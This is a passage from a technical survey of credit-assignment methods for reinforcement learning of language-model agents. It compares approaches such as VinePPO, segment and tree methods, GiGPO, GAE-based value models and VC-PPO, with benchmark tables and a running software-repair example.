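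The study makes a weaker case against GRPO than against PPO. A GRPO step needs neither a value model nor continuations, so it takes less compute than a step of either method in the table. The reported time savings are relative to PPO. The researchers also searched widely for good PPO settings, but for GRPO and RLOO they started from those settings and retuned only the KL penalty.

### Checking a value model with 256 continuations

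The same sampling can show how accurate a trained value model is. Kazemnejad and colleagues took states from MATH solutions by the 7-billion-parameter model and sampled 256 completions from each to estimate its true value, with a standard error of at most 0.03. They compared the predictions of PPO's value model with these estimates.

When five possible next steps were sampled from the same state, PPO's value model gave the best one the highest prediction at close to the chance rate of one in five for most of training. VinePPO's estimates identified the best step far more reliably throughout. PPO's value models did poorly on this test even though they scored between 0.7 and 0.9 across tasks on the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in true values that the predictions account for.

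The two findings are compatible, because most of the variation may lie between problems. Suppose half the states belong to easy problems with values around 0.8 and half to hard problems with values around 0.2, and each step moves the value up or down by 0.1. A model that recognises only the difficulty of the problem then has an explained variance of

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.9

yet it cannot rank two steps from the same state. A developer who wants to know whether a value model can assign credit should therefore test it on alternative steps from shared states.

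The value model's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, while the errors of the sampled estimates shrank. The researchers suspect that the value model had memorised the openings of solutions, which resemble one another, and could not generalise to the more varied later steps. The sampled estimates improve because the outcome becomes more settled as a solution progresses.

The share of predictions within 0.05 of the true value rose to 65% for the value model and stayed between 70% and 90% for VinePPO. VinePPO's result is surprisingly good for an average of nine continuations. That average can only be a multiple of 1/9, and the closest multiples to 0.5 are 4/9 and 5/9, which are both more than 0.05 away. The estimate for a state with an even chance of success is therefore always counted as wrong. Most of the tested states must have been close to certain success or certain failure,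 where a few continuations are enough. An agent whose chance of success stays near 50% for most of a job would need more continuations.

### Fewer measurements with segments

One way to cut the cost is to measure values at fewer points. VinePPO divides a solution at line breaks and punctuation. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, instead place the boundaries according to the policy's own uncertainty. If the policy chose a token with probability p, and V_other is the average value after the alternatives, then

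A = V(after the token) − V(before) = (1 − p) · (V(after the token) − V_other)

With scores between 0 and 1, the advantage of a token with a probability of 0.9 must be between -0.1 and 0.1. SPO-chain, a method for short solutions, marks every token with a probability below 0.9 as a cutpoint and ends a segment after every five cutpoints. It estimates the value at each boundary from nine continuations. All the cutpoints in a segment share the segment's advantage, and a mask removes the other tokens from the loss.

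Guo and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K and tested the mask separately. These are the test accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Loss on all tokens | Loss on cutpoints only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| SPO-chain | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The full method beats ordinary GRPO by 11 points, but adding the mask alone to GRPO gains almost eight points without extra sampling. When both methods use the mask, measuring the segments adds only 3.1 points. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mask also reduces overfitting, because training skips tokens to which the policy already assigns a probability close to 1.

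Shortening segments from five cutpoints to two improved results only slightly, while segments of 100 did much worse. On MATH with DeepSeekMath 7B, the method performed about as well as VinePPO while measuring far fewer states.

### Trees that reuse the continuations

VinePPO and SPO-chain throw the continuations away after measuring with them. A tree keeps them as training data. In the version that Guo and colleagues call SPO-tree, the policy writes six openings of fixed length, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, for 216 complete solutions per question. The calculation runs backwards from the ends:

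1. The value of a finished solution is its score.
2. The value of any earlier segment is the average value of its six continuations.
3. The advantage of a segment is its value minus the average of its siblings, the six segments that started from the same point.

Sharing the openings reduces the number of tokens the policy has to generate. With 600-token segments, it generates 25,200 tokens to produce the first 1,200 tokens of all 216 solutions, compared with 259,200 if it wrote each solution separately. The estimates are most precise near the beginning, where each segment's value is estimated from 36 solutions. But everything after the first 1,200 tokens is one segment with one score, so most tokens in a long solution still receive the same credit.

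A tree also produces many solutions to the same question, so a batch covers few questions. Guo and colleagues generated trees for 16 questions at a time and spread the solutions over the next eight updates, so that each update covered 128 questions.

They compared SPO-tree with GRPO on MATH, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. Training allowed at most 4,000 tokens of context. The accuracy on 500 test problems depended strongly on how much room the model had to answer:

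| Context in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

Most of SPO-tree's lead over GRPO disappears when the model can write without a length limit, so SPO-tree seems mainly to have taught it to reach answers sooner. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the tree, because SPO-tree used the cutpoint mask and GRPO did not.

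*TreeRL* (2025) computes credit from a tree differently. It adds a step's gain over its parent to its gain over the root, and divides by the square root of the number of finished solutions below the step, which reduces the weight of widely shared steps:

credit(n) = [ (V(n) − V(parent)) + (V(n) − V(root)) ] / √(finished solutions below n)

With exact values and before the division, diagnosis A gets 0.3 + 0.3 = +0.6. The patch after it contributed nothing but still gets 0 + 0.3 = +0.3. Both patches get the same bonus, so the bonus favours neither on average, but it brings back some of the noise that separate values would have removed.

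For agents, *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses complete agent steps as the nodes of the tree, so branches share tool calls as well as tokens. Branches can also be unevenly spaced. *SIPO* (2026) describes Zong and colleagues' scheme for search agents, which begins with a few complete attempts and adds branches over several rounds. It branches where the policy's text was improbable and avoids places that already have many branches. Improbable text marks a point where the policy had a real choice, but the choice may not matter. For example, the repair agent's two patches are equally likely and equally good.

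### Restoring the environment

Every method described so far has to return to an earlier state. This is easy for pure text, such as a mathematical solution, because the state is the text and the policy can read it again. Kazemnejad and colleagues took the idea from a 2015 reinforcement learning method that works only where a program can reset the environment to an intermediate state, which simulators rarely allow.

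If an agent changes files, a website or a database, the training code has to restore them to their state at the chosen step before every continuation. If it gives the repair agent the conversation up to the diagnosis but doesn't undo the patch from the original attempt, the continuation starts with the bug already fixed, and the measured value of the state before the patch is too high.

There are two common ways to do this. The code can save a copy of the whole environment at each boundary, such as a virtual machine's disk and database. Or it can start a fresh environment and repeat the recorded actions, as Kim and colleagues did for their guided starts, which works only if each action has the same effect the second time. Neither is possible on a live service that the developer doesn't control, where a sent message or a completed purchase can't be undone. The developer then needs a simulated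 copy of the service or a method that doesn't require returning to earlier states.

Even where restoring works, it takes time that a token count doesn't include. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods for training a 4-billion-parameter agent on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld. A small version of SPO-tree generated 35% fewer tokens per training step than GRPO, but each step took 7.2 minutes instead of 3.4. They attribute the extra time to restoring environments and to branches having to wait for earlier ones to finish.

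### Measuring only the turn that seems to matter

If most turns are routine, a developer can save most of the cost by measuring only a few. Jung and colleagues use a language model to choose them. Their method, PROVER, works on groups of eight attempts in which one, two or three succeeded:

1. It takes the shortest successful attempt in the group.
2. A separate model, the judge, compares this attempt with the failures and picks up to four consecutive turns that seem to have made the difference.
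3. The code restores the environment to just before and just after these turns, and the policy continues eight times from each point.
4. If the success rate is higher after the turns than before them, the difference is added to the GRPO advantage of the tokens in those turns.

The judge only chooses where to measure, and the amount of credit depends on the continuations. The group in the running example has four passes and wouldn't qualify, so suppose attempt 5 had failed. The three remaining passes all contain diagnosis A, and each has a GRPO advantage of 1 − 3/8 = 0.625, without dividing by the standard deviation. If the judge picks the diagnosis and the measurement equals its average of +0.3, the diagnosis gets 0.625 + 0.3 = 0.925 and the other turns keep 0.625.

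Dropping negative measurements introduces bias, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. If the judge picks the patch instead, the true gain is zero, but some measurements are positive by chance, so the average bonus is about 0.08. This does little harm if the judge picks patches X and Y equally often, because both get the same undeserved bonus. However, the update is no longer an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient.

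Jung and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on ALFWorld, the simulated shopping site WebShop and a question-answering task with a search tool. These are the average success rates over the three tasks, in per cent:

| Method | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as PROVER has continuations | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| SPO-tree | 42.4 | 60.4 |
| SPO-chain | 50.5 | 60.6 |
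| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The second row matters most because it answers an objection that the VinePPO study leaves open, that the gains might come from the additional rollouts alone. GRPO gained nothing on average from the same number of additional rollouts, so the benefit came from how PROVER used them. The SPO results are weaker evidence, because Jung and colleagues had to simplify both versions to make them practical for agents. Their tree also had only two branches at each point, so some values were estimated from two finished attempts.

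The choice of turns also matters. The 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 59.7% when trained with randomly chosen turns, about the same as with plain GRPO. On the search task, 19.5% of the random segments showed a positive gain, compared with 62.5% of the segments the judge picked in the main runs. A larger judge did not produce a better agent.

PROVER generated 2% to 17% more tokens than GRPO, depending on the task. Its training steps took 10% longer on ALFWorld and 62% longer on the search task. The reported variation comes from repeated evaluations, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

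### Comparing attempts at a shared state

A group of attempts may already contain the needed comparisons. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, noticed that agents starting from the same situation often return to the same web page or the same room. Their method, GiGPO, looks for these repeated states after the attempts have finished, so it needs no continuations and never restores anything. It gives each action the sum of two advantages:

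A = A^E + ω · A^S

The episode-level advantage A^E is the usual group-relative one. For the step-level advantage A^S, the code collects all actions that any attempt took from the same state and compares each action's later return with the average return in that set. The experiments use a weight ω of 1 and cover both levels with and without division by the standard deviation.

To apply this to the eight repair attempts, suppose the agent writes its diagnosis into a notes file, so that the environment differs after A and after B. Without division by the standard deviation:

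- Before the diagnosis, all eight attempts are in the same state. The comparison mean is 0.5, the same as for the whole group, so the step level repeats the episode level and only doubles the advantage.
- After diagnosis A, the comparison set consists of the four attempts with A, whose mean is 0.75. A pass now gets +0.25 at the step level and a failure −0.75.
- After diagnosis B, the mean is 0.25. A pass gets +0.75 and a failure −0.25.

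GiGPO therefore doesn't correct the misleading credit for the diagnosis in attempts 4 and 5. It helps at later turns, where comparing attempts from the same state keeps the patch from getting credit or blame for the quality of the diagnosis before it. But GiGPO adds this comparison to the one across the whole group, so only half of the correction remains. After A, the sum is (R − 0.5) + (R − 0.75) = 2(R − 0.625), which is twice the advantage from a baseline halfway between the group's mean and the state's.

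GiGPO can also discount the return for each step of delay. In an example from the paper, a shopping agent opens the wrong product, goes back to the list and then opens the right one. Both clicks started from the same page and led to the same purchase. With a discount of 0.95 per step, a click four steps before the end has a return of 0.81 and one two steps before the end has 0.90, so the method ranks the click on the right product higher. However, this ranking reflects how soon the purchase followed each click, so a useful detour would also rank below a shortcut.

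Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld and WebShop, and two later groups have run GiGPO again. The table gives the success rates for GRPO and GiGPO in per cent. For the original study it shows the version without division by the standard deviation:

| Study | Model | ALFWorld: GRPO → GiGPO | WebShop: GRPO → GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8 → 86.1 | 56.8 → 67.4 |
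| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 → 90.2 | 66.1 → 75.2 |
| *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.3 → 85.2 | 52.2 → 62.3 |
| *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8 → 89.5 | 67.2 → 74.8 |
| Jung and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B | 84.1 → 85.8 | 42.5 → 44.6 |
| Jung and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 93.8 → 97.0 | 45.7 → 40.9 |

The gains of about 10 points appear with the original models but nearly vanish with newer ones. On ALFWorld, this may be because GRPO was already close to the maximum. That can't explain the WebShop result, where the 4-billion-parameter model had plenty of room to improve but did worse. Jung and colleagues also used different prompts and a limit of 15 turns, so the model is not the only difference.

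Another possible reason is that the method depends on agents wandering. Early in the training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than a fifth of the repeated states on ALFWorld were visited at least ten times in a group of eight attempts, because the agent kept going in circles. By the end, most were visited six to eight times, which Feng and colleagues interpret as all eight attempts following the same successful route. If every attempt also takes the same action at a state, any difference in their results from there is due to luck.

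The extra computation is negligible, about half a second in a training step of six minutes.

### States that never match, and states that only seem to

Matching needs a rule for when two states are the same. Under a strict rule, a page that shows a clock never matches itself on a later visit, because the time has changed. A loose rule can match states that differ in ways that matter. Feng and colleagues found that fewer than 35% of the states on ALFWorld had no match, and for those states GiGPO falls back to plain GRPO. But they compared only what the environment showed, so two states could match even if the agent had reached them in different ways.

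This can group decisions that have little in common. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes an ALFWorld task in which the agent twice stands at the same countertop with empty hands. The two visits count as one state, even though on one of them the agent has already found and moved the target object and has much less left to do.

Matches become scarce when steps must also have the same history. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Liu, 2026) found that under this rule, 33.7% of steps on WebShop and 44.5% on ALFWorld got no step-level signal, because either no other attempt shared their history or all those that did had the same return.

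Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, replace the yes-or-no match with a degree of similarity. Their method, ProxMO, compares the words of two observations, giving more weight to rare words, and gets a similarity between 0 and 1. The baseline for attempt i at step t is then a weighted average over all attempts in the group at the same step:

B = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Rⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(similarity(i, j) / 0.1)

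A state with a similarity of 1 counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as one with 0.8. Every state has a comparison, but some comparisons are very weak. The sum includes the attempt itself, whose similarity is always 1. If the other seven states each have a similarity of 0.5, the attempt's own return makes up 95% of its baseline, and its step-level advantage is close to zero. Word overlap can also mislead, since the logs of a passed test and a failed test may differ by a single word.

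ProxMO reached 90.6% on ALFWorld and 67.1% on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 5 points above GiGPO on each. With 7 billion parameters, it was 5 points ahead on ALFWorld and less than 2 points ahead on WebShop. It added about 1% to training time. The gain doesn't come from soft matching alone, because ProxMO also changes how much successes and failures count according to the task's difficulty. But removing soft matching lowered performance more than removing this reweighting.

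*Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) matches states at both ends of an action by merging a group's attempts into a graph. Each distinct observation is a node, and each action is an edge from one node to the next. A node's value is the average return of all visits to it, and an action's credit is the difference in value between the two nodes it connects. VinePPO uses the same formula but estimates the values from fresh continuations instead of the group's existing attempts.

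The fourth repair attempt, with diagnosis A, patch Y and a failed test, shows how the methods differ. The advantages below leave out any division by a standard deviation, and the last row uses exact values:

| Method | Read | Diagnose A | Patch Y | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| GiGPO, step level only | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Graph | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
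| Many continuations per state | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.8 |

The graph gives the good diagnosis positive credit even though the attempt failed. It also gives patch Y negative credit, because only two attempts combined A with Y and one of them failed by bad luck. The number of visits limits how accurate the graph's estimates can be.

A loose match does more damage in a graph than in GiGPO. GiGPO uses the matched states only for a baseline, and a poor baseline adds noise but leaves the average update nearly unchanged. A graph also uses them to determine where an action led. If the repair agent keeps its diagnosis in its reasoning and writes no notes file, the files on disk are identical after A and B. A graph built only from the files merges the two states, so the diagnosis gets no credit. Wang and colleagues add the ordinary episode-level advantage to the graph's credit, which would still reinforce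 the diagnosis here. They report success rates up to 22.2% higher than GRPO's on ALFWorld and up to 14.4% higher on WebShop.

Fan and Liu compare actions only between attempts with the same recent history. Where no such comparison is possible, they use the change in estimated value from one state to the next. They calculate these values by averaging estimates based on shorter and longer histories, giving more weight to estimates with many visits and consistent outcomes. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, their method had a success rate of 90.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 87.8% for the best competing method, and 71.5% on WebShop, compared with 67.6%.

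ALFWorld and WebShop suit matching unusually well because their text descriptions are short and their sets of rooms and pages are limited. In software repair, two agents rarely leave exactly the same files behind. Before adopting a matching method, a developer can look through a few groups of finished attempts and count the steps that match a step in another attempt where the agent acted differently and got a different outcome. If there are few such steps, restarting the policy at selected turns is a better use of effort, provided the environment can be restored.

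## Training a value model to spread the reward over the steps

A developer can train a value model to predict a state's value instead of measuring it by running the policy again from that state. PPO uses such a model, also called a critic, but GRPO dropped it. The critic is usually a language model whose output layer returns one number instead of token probabilities. It predicts the value at every token in a single pass, without needing to restore environments or encounter the same state more than once.

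### From one score to an advantage for each step

One training step of PPO runs as follows:

1. The policy attempts a batch of tasks, and the verifier scores each attempt.
2. The value model predicts V(sₜ) at every step of every attempt.
3. The training code compares neighbouring predictions and turns the differences into advantages.
4. The policy trains on these advantages with the clipped objective.
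5. The value model trains to predict the scores better.

The last step is ordinary regression, which trains the value model to reduce the squared difference between its prediction for each state and a target. The simplest target is the final score R, which is the same for every state in an attempt. This works because the prediction with the smallest squared error for a state is the average of its targets. After diagnosis A, the repair agent's target is 1 in 80% of attempts and 0 in the rest, so the best prediction is 0.8. A long text rarely occurs twice, so in practice the value model has to generalise from similar states.

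Step 3 starts from the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the value model predicted before an action and what it predicts afterwards:

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

With an outcome-only reward and no discount (γ = 1), δ is the change in predicted value at every step before the last. At the last step, δ is the score minus the last prediction, because the value after the end counts as zero. The fourth repair attempt chose diagnosis A and failed the tests. With exact values, δ at its four steps is 0, +0.3, 0 and −0.8.

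Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these errors and gives later ones less weight. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed it to train simulated robots to walk:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The code works backwards from the end, using Âₜ = δₜ + γλ Âₜ₊₁. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead an action's advantage looks. For the fourth attempt, with γ = 1 and exact values:

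| Method | Read | Diagnose A | Patch Y | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.80 |
| λ = 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| λ = 0.95 | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| λ = 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Group baseline, undivided | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With λ = 0, the diagnosis gets exactly its true advantage, +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B, whether the tests pass or fail. The report gets the remaining part of the outcome, which is due to luck. After A, this is +0.2 if the tests pass and −0.8 if they fail, and after B it is +0.8 if they pass and −0.2 if they fail.

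With λ = 1, all the predictions in between cancel, and what remains is

Âₜ = R − V(sₜ)

This is the final score minus a baseline, as in GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The only difference is that GRPO subtracts the same number at every step of an attempt, while PPO subtracts the predicted value of the current state. The good diagnosis in the failed attempt still gets −0.5, even with a perfect value model.

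A perfect value model therefore helps little at λ = 1. Across the eight repair attempts, training with it favours patch X over patch Y by exactly as much as training with the group baseline, because each patch followed diagnosis A twice and diagnosis B twice. After diagnosis A, the typical error in the patch's advantage falls only from 0.5 to 0.4, because randomness in the test results still affects the advantage at every turn, and removing that effect requires a lower λ.

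### What a lower λ costs

A lower λ relies more on the value model, which may be wrong. Suppose it has learned that half of all repairs succeed but has not learned to tell the diagnoses apart, so it predicts 0.5 everywhere. At λ = 0, the diagnosis then gets an advantage of zero in every attempt, and the report gets all the credit or blame. More attempts don't help, because the average itself is wrong. The table shows the advantage of diagnosis A for an exact value model and for this blind one:

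| λ | Spread, either model | Average, exact model | Average, blind model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | +0.30 | +0.075 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | +0.30 | +0.27 |
| 1 | 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

This is bootstrapping bias, which comes from using the value model's predictions in place of real outcomes. At λ = 1, the estimates are correct on average, however bad the predictions are. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise because a biased method can converge to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

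A λ below 1 causes bias only when the value model is wrong, whereas a discount factor γ below 1 always does, because it reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.999 per token, a correct answer after 1,000 tokens counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one, so discounting favors shorter reasoning.

Distance makes the choice of λ far more important. The final score enters the advantage of a token n steps before the end with weight λⁿ:

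| λ | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 0.95, a common default, the weight halves every 13.5 tokens. If 1,000 tokens separate the diagnosis from the test result, the blind value model gives the diagnosis no usable signal. With exact values, this distance would not matter, because the change in value at the diagnosis would already give it credit.

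But the same shrinking can stop the value model from becoming accurate. Many PPO programs also use GAE to compute the value model's training targets, as Âₜ + V(sₜ). At λ = 0.95, the target for an early token in a long answer consists almost entirely of the model's own predictions over roughly the next 20 tokens. The final score therefore takes many updates to affect the predictions for early tokens, and errors in later predictions spread to earlier ones.

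### Repairing PPO for long reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with PPO's usual settings. The model's answers became much shorter soon after training started, and its accuracy fell.

Yuan and colleagues found a second cause in how the value model was initialized. Developers often copy it from a reward model, which is trained to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished text a low score. As a value model, the copy predicts values that rise along the response regardless of quality. Early tokens have more of this rise ahead of them, so their advantages are too high, and Yuan and colleagues blame this for the shorter answers. The rise can't be the whole explanation, though, because a bonus that depended only on position would cancel on average, like any baseline.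 To push the policy in one direction, the predicted values must also have been higher after some next tokens than after others.

Their method, VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO), makes two changes:

- **Value pretraining.** The policy stays frozen and generates responses while the value model learns to predict their final scores. Policy training starts only afterwards.
- **Separate λ.** The value model's targets use λ = 1, so every token's target is the real score. The policy's advantages keep a lower λ to reduce noise.

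These are the accuracies on AIME problems with up to 8,000 tokens of context:

| Method | λ for the policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | none | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4% |

Pretraining the value model stopped the collapse in length. After 100 steps of policy training, 100 steps of pretraining gave 30.1%, compared with 20.6% for 50 steps and 25.1% for 150. The value model's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the model only gets the scale of its predictions right in the fast phase, and learns which tokens help in the slow phase.

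The results for separate λ are harder to interpret. The run labelled as lacking this change has the same AIME accuracy (29.4%) as the run with λ = 1 for the policy, and nearly the same scores elsewhere, so it probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, no run combined pretraining with λ = 0.95 for both, and we don't know how much shrunken value targets hurt. The policy did gain about 12 points from a λ slightly below 1. At λ = 0.95, nearly all of a token's credit came from predictions over the next few dozen tokens, so this value model must have learned something useful about individual steps.

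The paper's headline gain, from 5.6% to 49.0%, seems to be measured from PPO at 8,000 tokens to VC-PPO at 16,000. At 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9%, but their scores on science questions and programming problems were within a point of each other.

### Why a larger value model may not help

VC-PPO's lead did not hold in a later comparison. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with VC-PPO and GRPO. VC-PPO learned faster early on, but the two methods finished about level over six benchmarks, with VC-PPO at 50.4% and GRPO at 50.2%.

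They then froze the policy to study the value model separately. They estimated true values by sampling continuations and trained value models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict them, with ten random seeds for each size. The larger models were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and results varied widely between seeds. When several possible next steps started from the same state, an ordinary value model picked the best of two 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%), the best of four 39% (guessing, 25%) and the best of eight 20% (guessing, 12.5%). Kazemnejad and colleagues had found similarly weak ranking in PPO's value models.

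Shan and colleagues argue that one pass through a network of any size involves too little sequential computation to judge a half-finished proof. Their critic instead reasons in words before scoring the policy's chance of success from 0 to 10. It is trained by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (R − v)², where v is the score divided by 10. The prompt also states the policy's size and recent average reward, because the value of a state depends on which policy has to finish the solution. The trained 8-billion-parameter critic had a mean squared error of 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5 given the same prompt.

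The reasoning critic picked the best of eight steps 33% of the time. The policy trained with it averaged 51.9%, 1.5 points above VC-PPO, but each training step took about 2.1 times as much computation. The critic's accuracy improved with size, unlike that of ordinary value models, which supports the argument about sequential computation. Most of the policy's gain came from two of the six benchmarks, and on AIME 2025 it scored slightly below GRPO.

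### One value per turn

An agent's run divides naturally into turns, and placing the values at the turn boundaries makes λ much easier to set. If the weight shrinks once per turn with λ = 0.95, the final score's direct weight at the first of 64 turns is still about 4%. The temporal-difference errors within a turn add up to the difference between the values at its start and end, so a turn-level advantage doesn't depend on the values predicted in between.

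*Turn-PPO* applies this directly. Its value model makes one prediction at the end of each observation, just before the policy responds, and all tokens of the response share one advantage. Clipping also applies to the response as a whole. The paper compares average rewards on WebShop and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes to target squares:

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO per token | PPO per turn |
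|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Both token-level and turn-level PPO avoided the collapse, so having a value model matters more here than whether it works on tokens or turns. The turn-level version scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher on WebShop, which could be chance, and considerably higher on Sokoban. Some of that gain may come from clipping whole turns.

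The token-level version required γ and λ to stay at 1, because even slightly lower values made training diverge. The turn-level version worked best with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9. The value model needed a learning rate 5 to 10 times the policy's. GRPO improved with more attempts per question, but PPO did best with a single attempt at each of many questions, because the variety kept the value model from overfitting.

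Sharing one advantage across a turn discards whatever the value model knows about its tokens. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, measured how much that is for one search agent. In the median trajectory, differences between turns made up 89.5% of the variation in the value model's predictions. That describes the predictions, not the true values, but it suggests that little is lost. They keep the remainder by adding a centred correction to each token:

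Â(token) = Â(turn) + β · (local estimate for the token − its average over the turn)

The local estimate is GAE cut off at the end of the turn. The corrections average to zero, so they don't change the turn's mean advantage.

*ArCHer*, by Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), goes further and trains separate models for the value of a state and for the value of an action. It works on two levels:

1. At the level of turns, an action-value model Q(s, a) learns to predict the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A state-value model V(s) learns the average of Q over responses that the policy would write in that state.
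2. At the level of tokens, the policy writes a new response in a stored state. The difference Q − V then serves as the reward for that response, and REINFORCE applies it to every token.

The second level doesn't interact with the environment. For the repair agent, the policy could write both diagnoses in the same stored state, and accurate models would score them +0.3 and −0.3 without running any tests. The first level can learn from old attempts because its targets use the current policy's responses, even when an earlier policy produced the data. But using λ = 0 introduces bootstrapping bias, and if Q can't distinguish A from B, the policy can't learn to distinguish them either.

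Zhou, Zanette and colleagues also derive worst-case bounds on the error in the advantages. The bound for a token-level value model is larger by a factor of γ√L, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, this factor is 7.6. The actual error may not be larger by the same factor.

The main ArCHer experiments used GPT-2, a model of about 100 million parameters, as the policy. In Twenty Questions, the agent has to identify one of 157 words and loses a point for each turn without a correct guess. PPO needed over 100,000 attempts at the game to average just above −17 points, while ArCHer reached the same average in fewer than 1,000. On WebShop, GPT-2 trained with ArCHer did better than the much larger GPT-3.5 did with expert-written prompts.

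This hundredfold reduction comes partly from reusing data, because ArCHer trains repeatedly on old attempts while PPO discards each batch after using it. On a similar game about cities, ArCHer's learning became unstable when it could reuse only the latest 48 attempts. The method suits tasks where interaction with the environment is the main constraint, such as conversations with people. A 7-billion-parameter policy also learned an easier version of Twenty Questions faster than GPT-2 did, but a model of that size is still small by current standards.

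### Memory and computation

The memory for a full-sized value model is easy to estimate. In the memory formula that Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give for *T1*, a 122-billion-parameter agent that works in a terminal, each parameter takes 6 bytes for weights and gradients and 12 for the optimiser. At 18 bytes per parameter, a value model takes

- 126 GB for 7 billion parameters,
- 576 GB for 32 billion,
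- about 2.2 TB for 122 billion,

before counting the activations that a long trajectory adds. The two networks can take turns on the same processors, as they do in *T1*, which saves hardware but takes time for moving data. The value model also has to read every trajectory and run its own updates, and pretraining adds attempts from which the policy learns nothing. On the other hand, PPO doesn't need a group of attempts at each task.

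A smaller value model needs less memory and compute. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that a 0.6-billion-parameter value model can guide an 8-billion-parameter policy, but less well than a full-sized one. Averaging the estimates of two small models barely helped when both started from the same weights and trained on the same data, because they made the same mistakes. Splitting the attempts at each question between the two models made their errors differ enough for the average to be useful. Two 1.7-billion-parameter value models guided a 14-billion-parameter policy to better results than standard PPO, with 20% less peak memory and about 20 seconds saved per training step. The full method also skips tokens on which the two models agree, so some of the improvement may come from that.

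### What to watch during training

During training, developers can compute explained variance (EV) from the final scores:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

A value model that predicts every score perfectly has an explained variance (EV) of 1, and one that always predicts the same number has an EV of 0. At λ = 1, the advantage is R − V, so EV is the share of the advantage's variance that the value model removes, as *Le Critique* (2026) points out. *Le Critique* also finds that EV is higher when value models are given information hidden from the policy.

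A negative EV means that the predictions add noise. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, write the quantity as

EV = (variance of the true values − variance of the model's errors) / Var(R)

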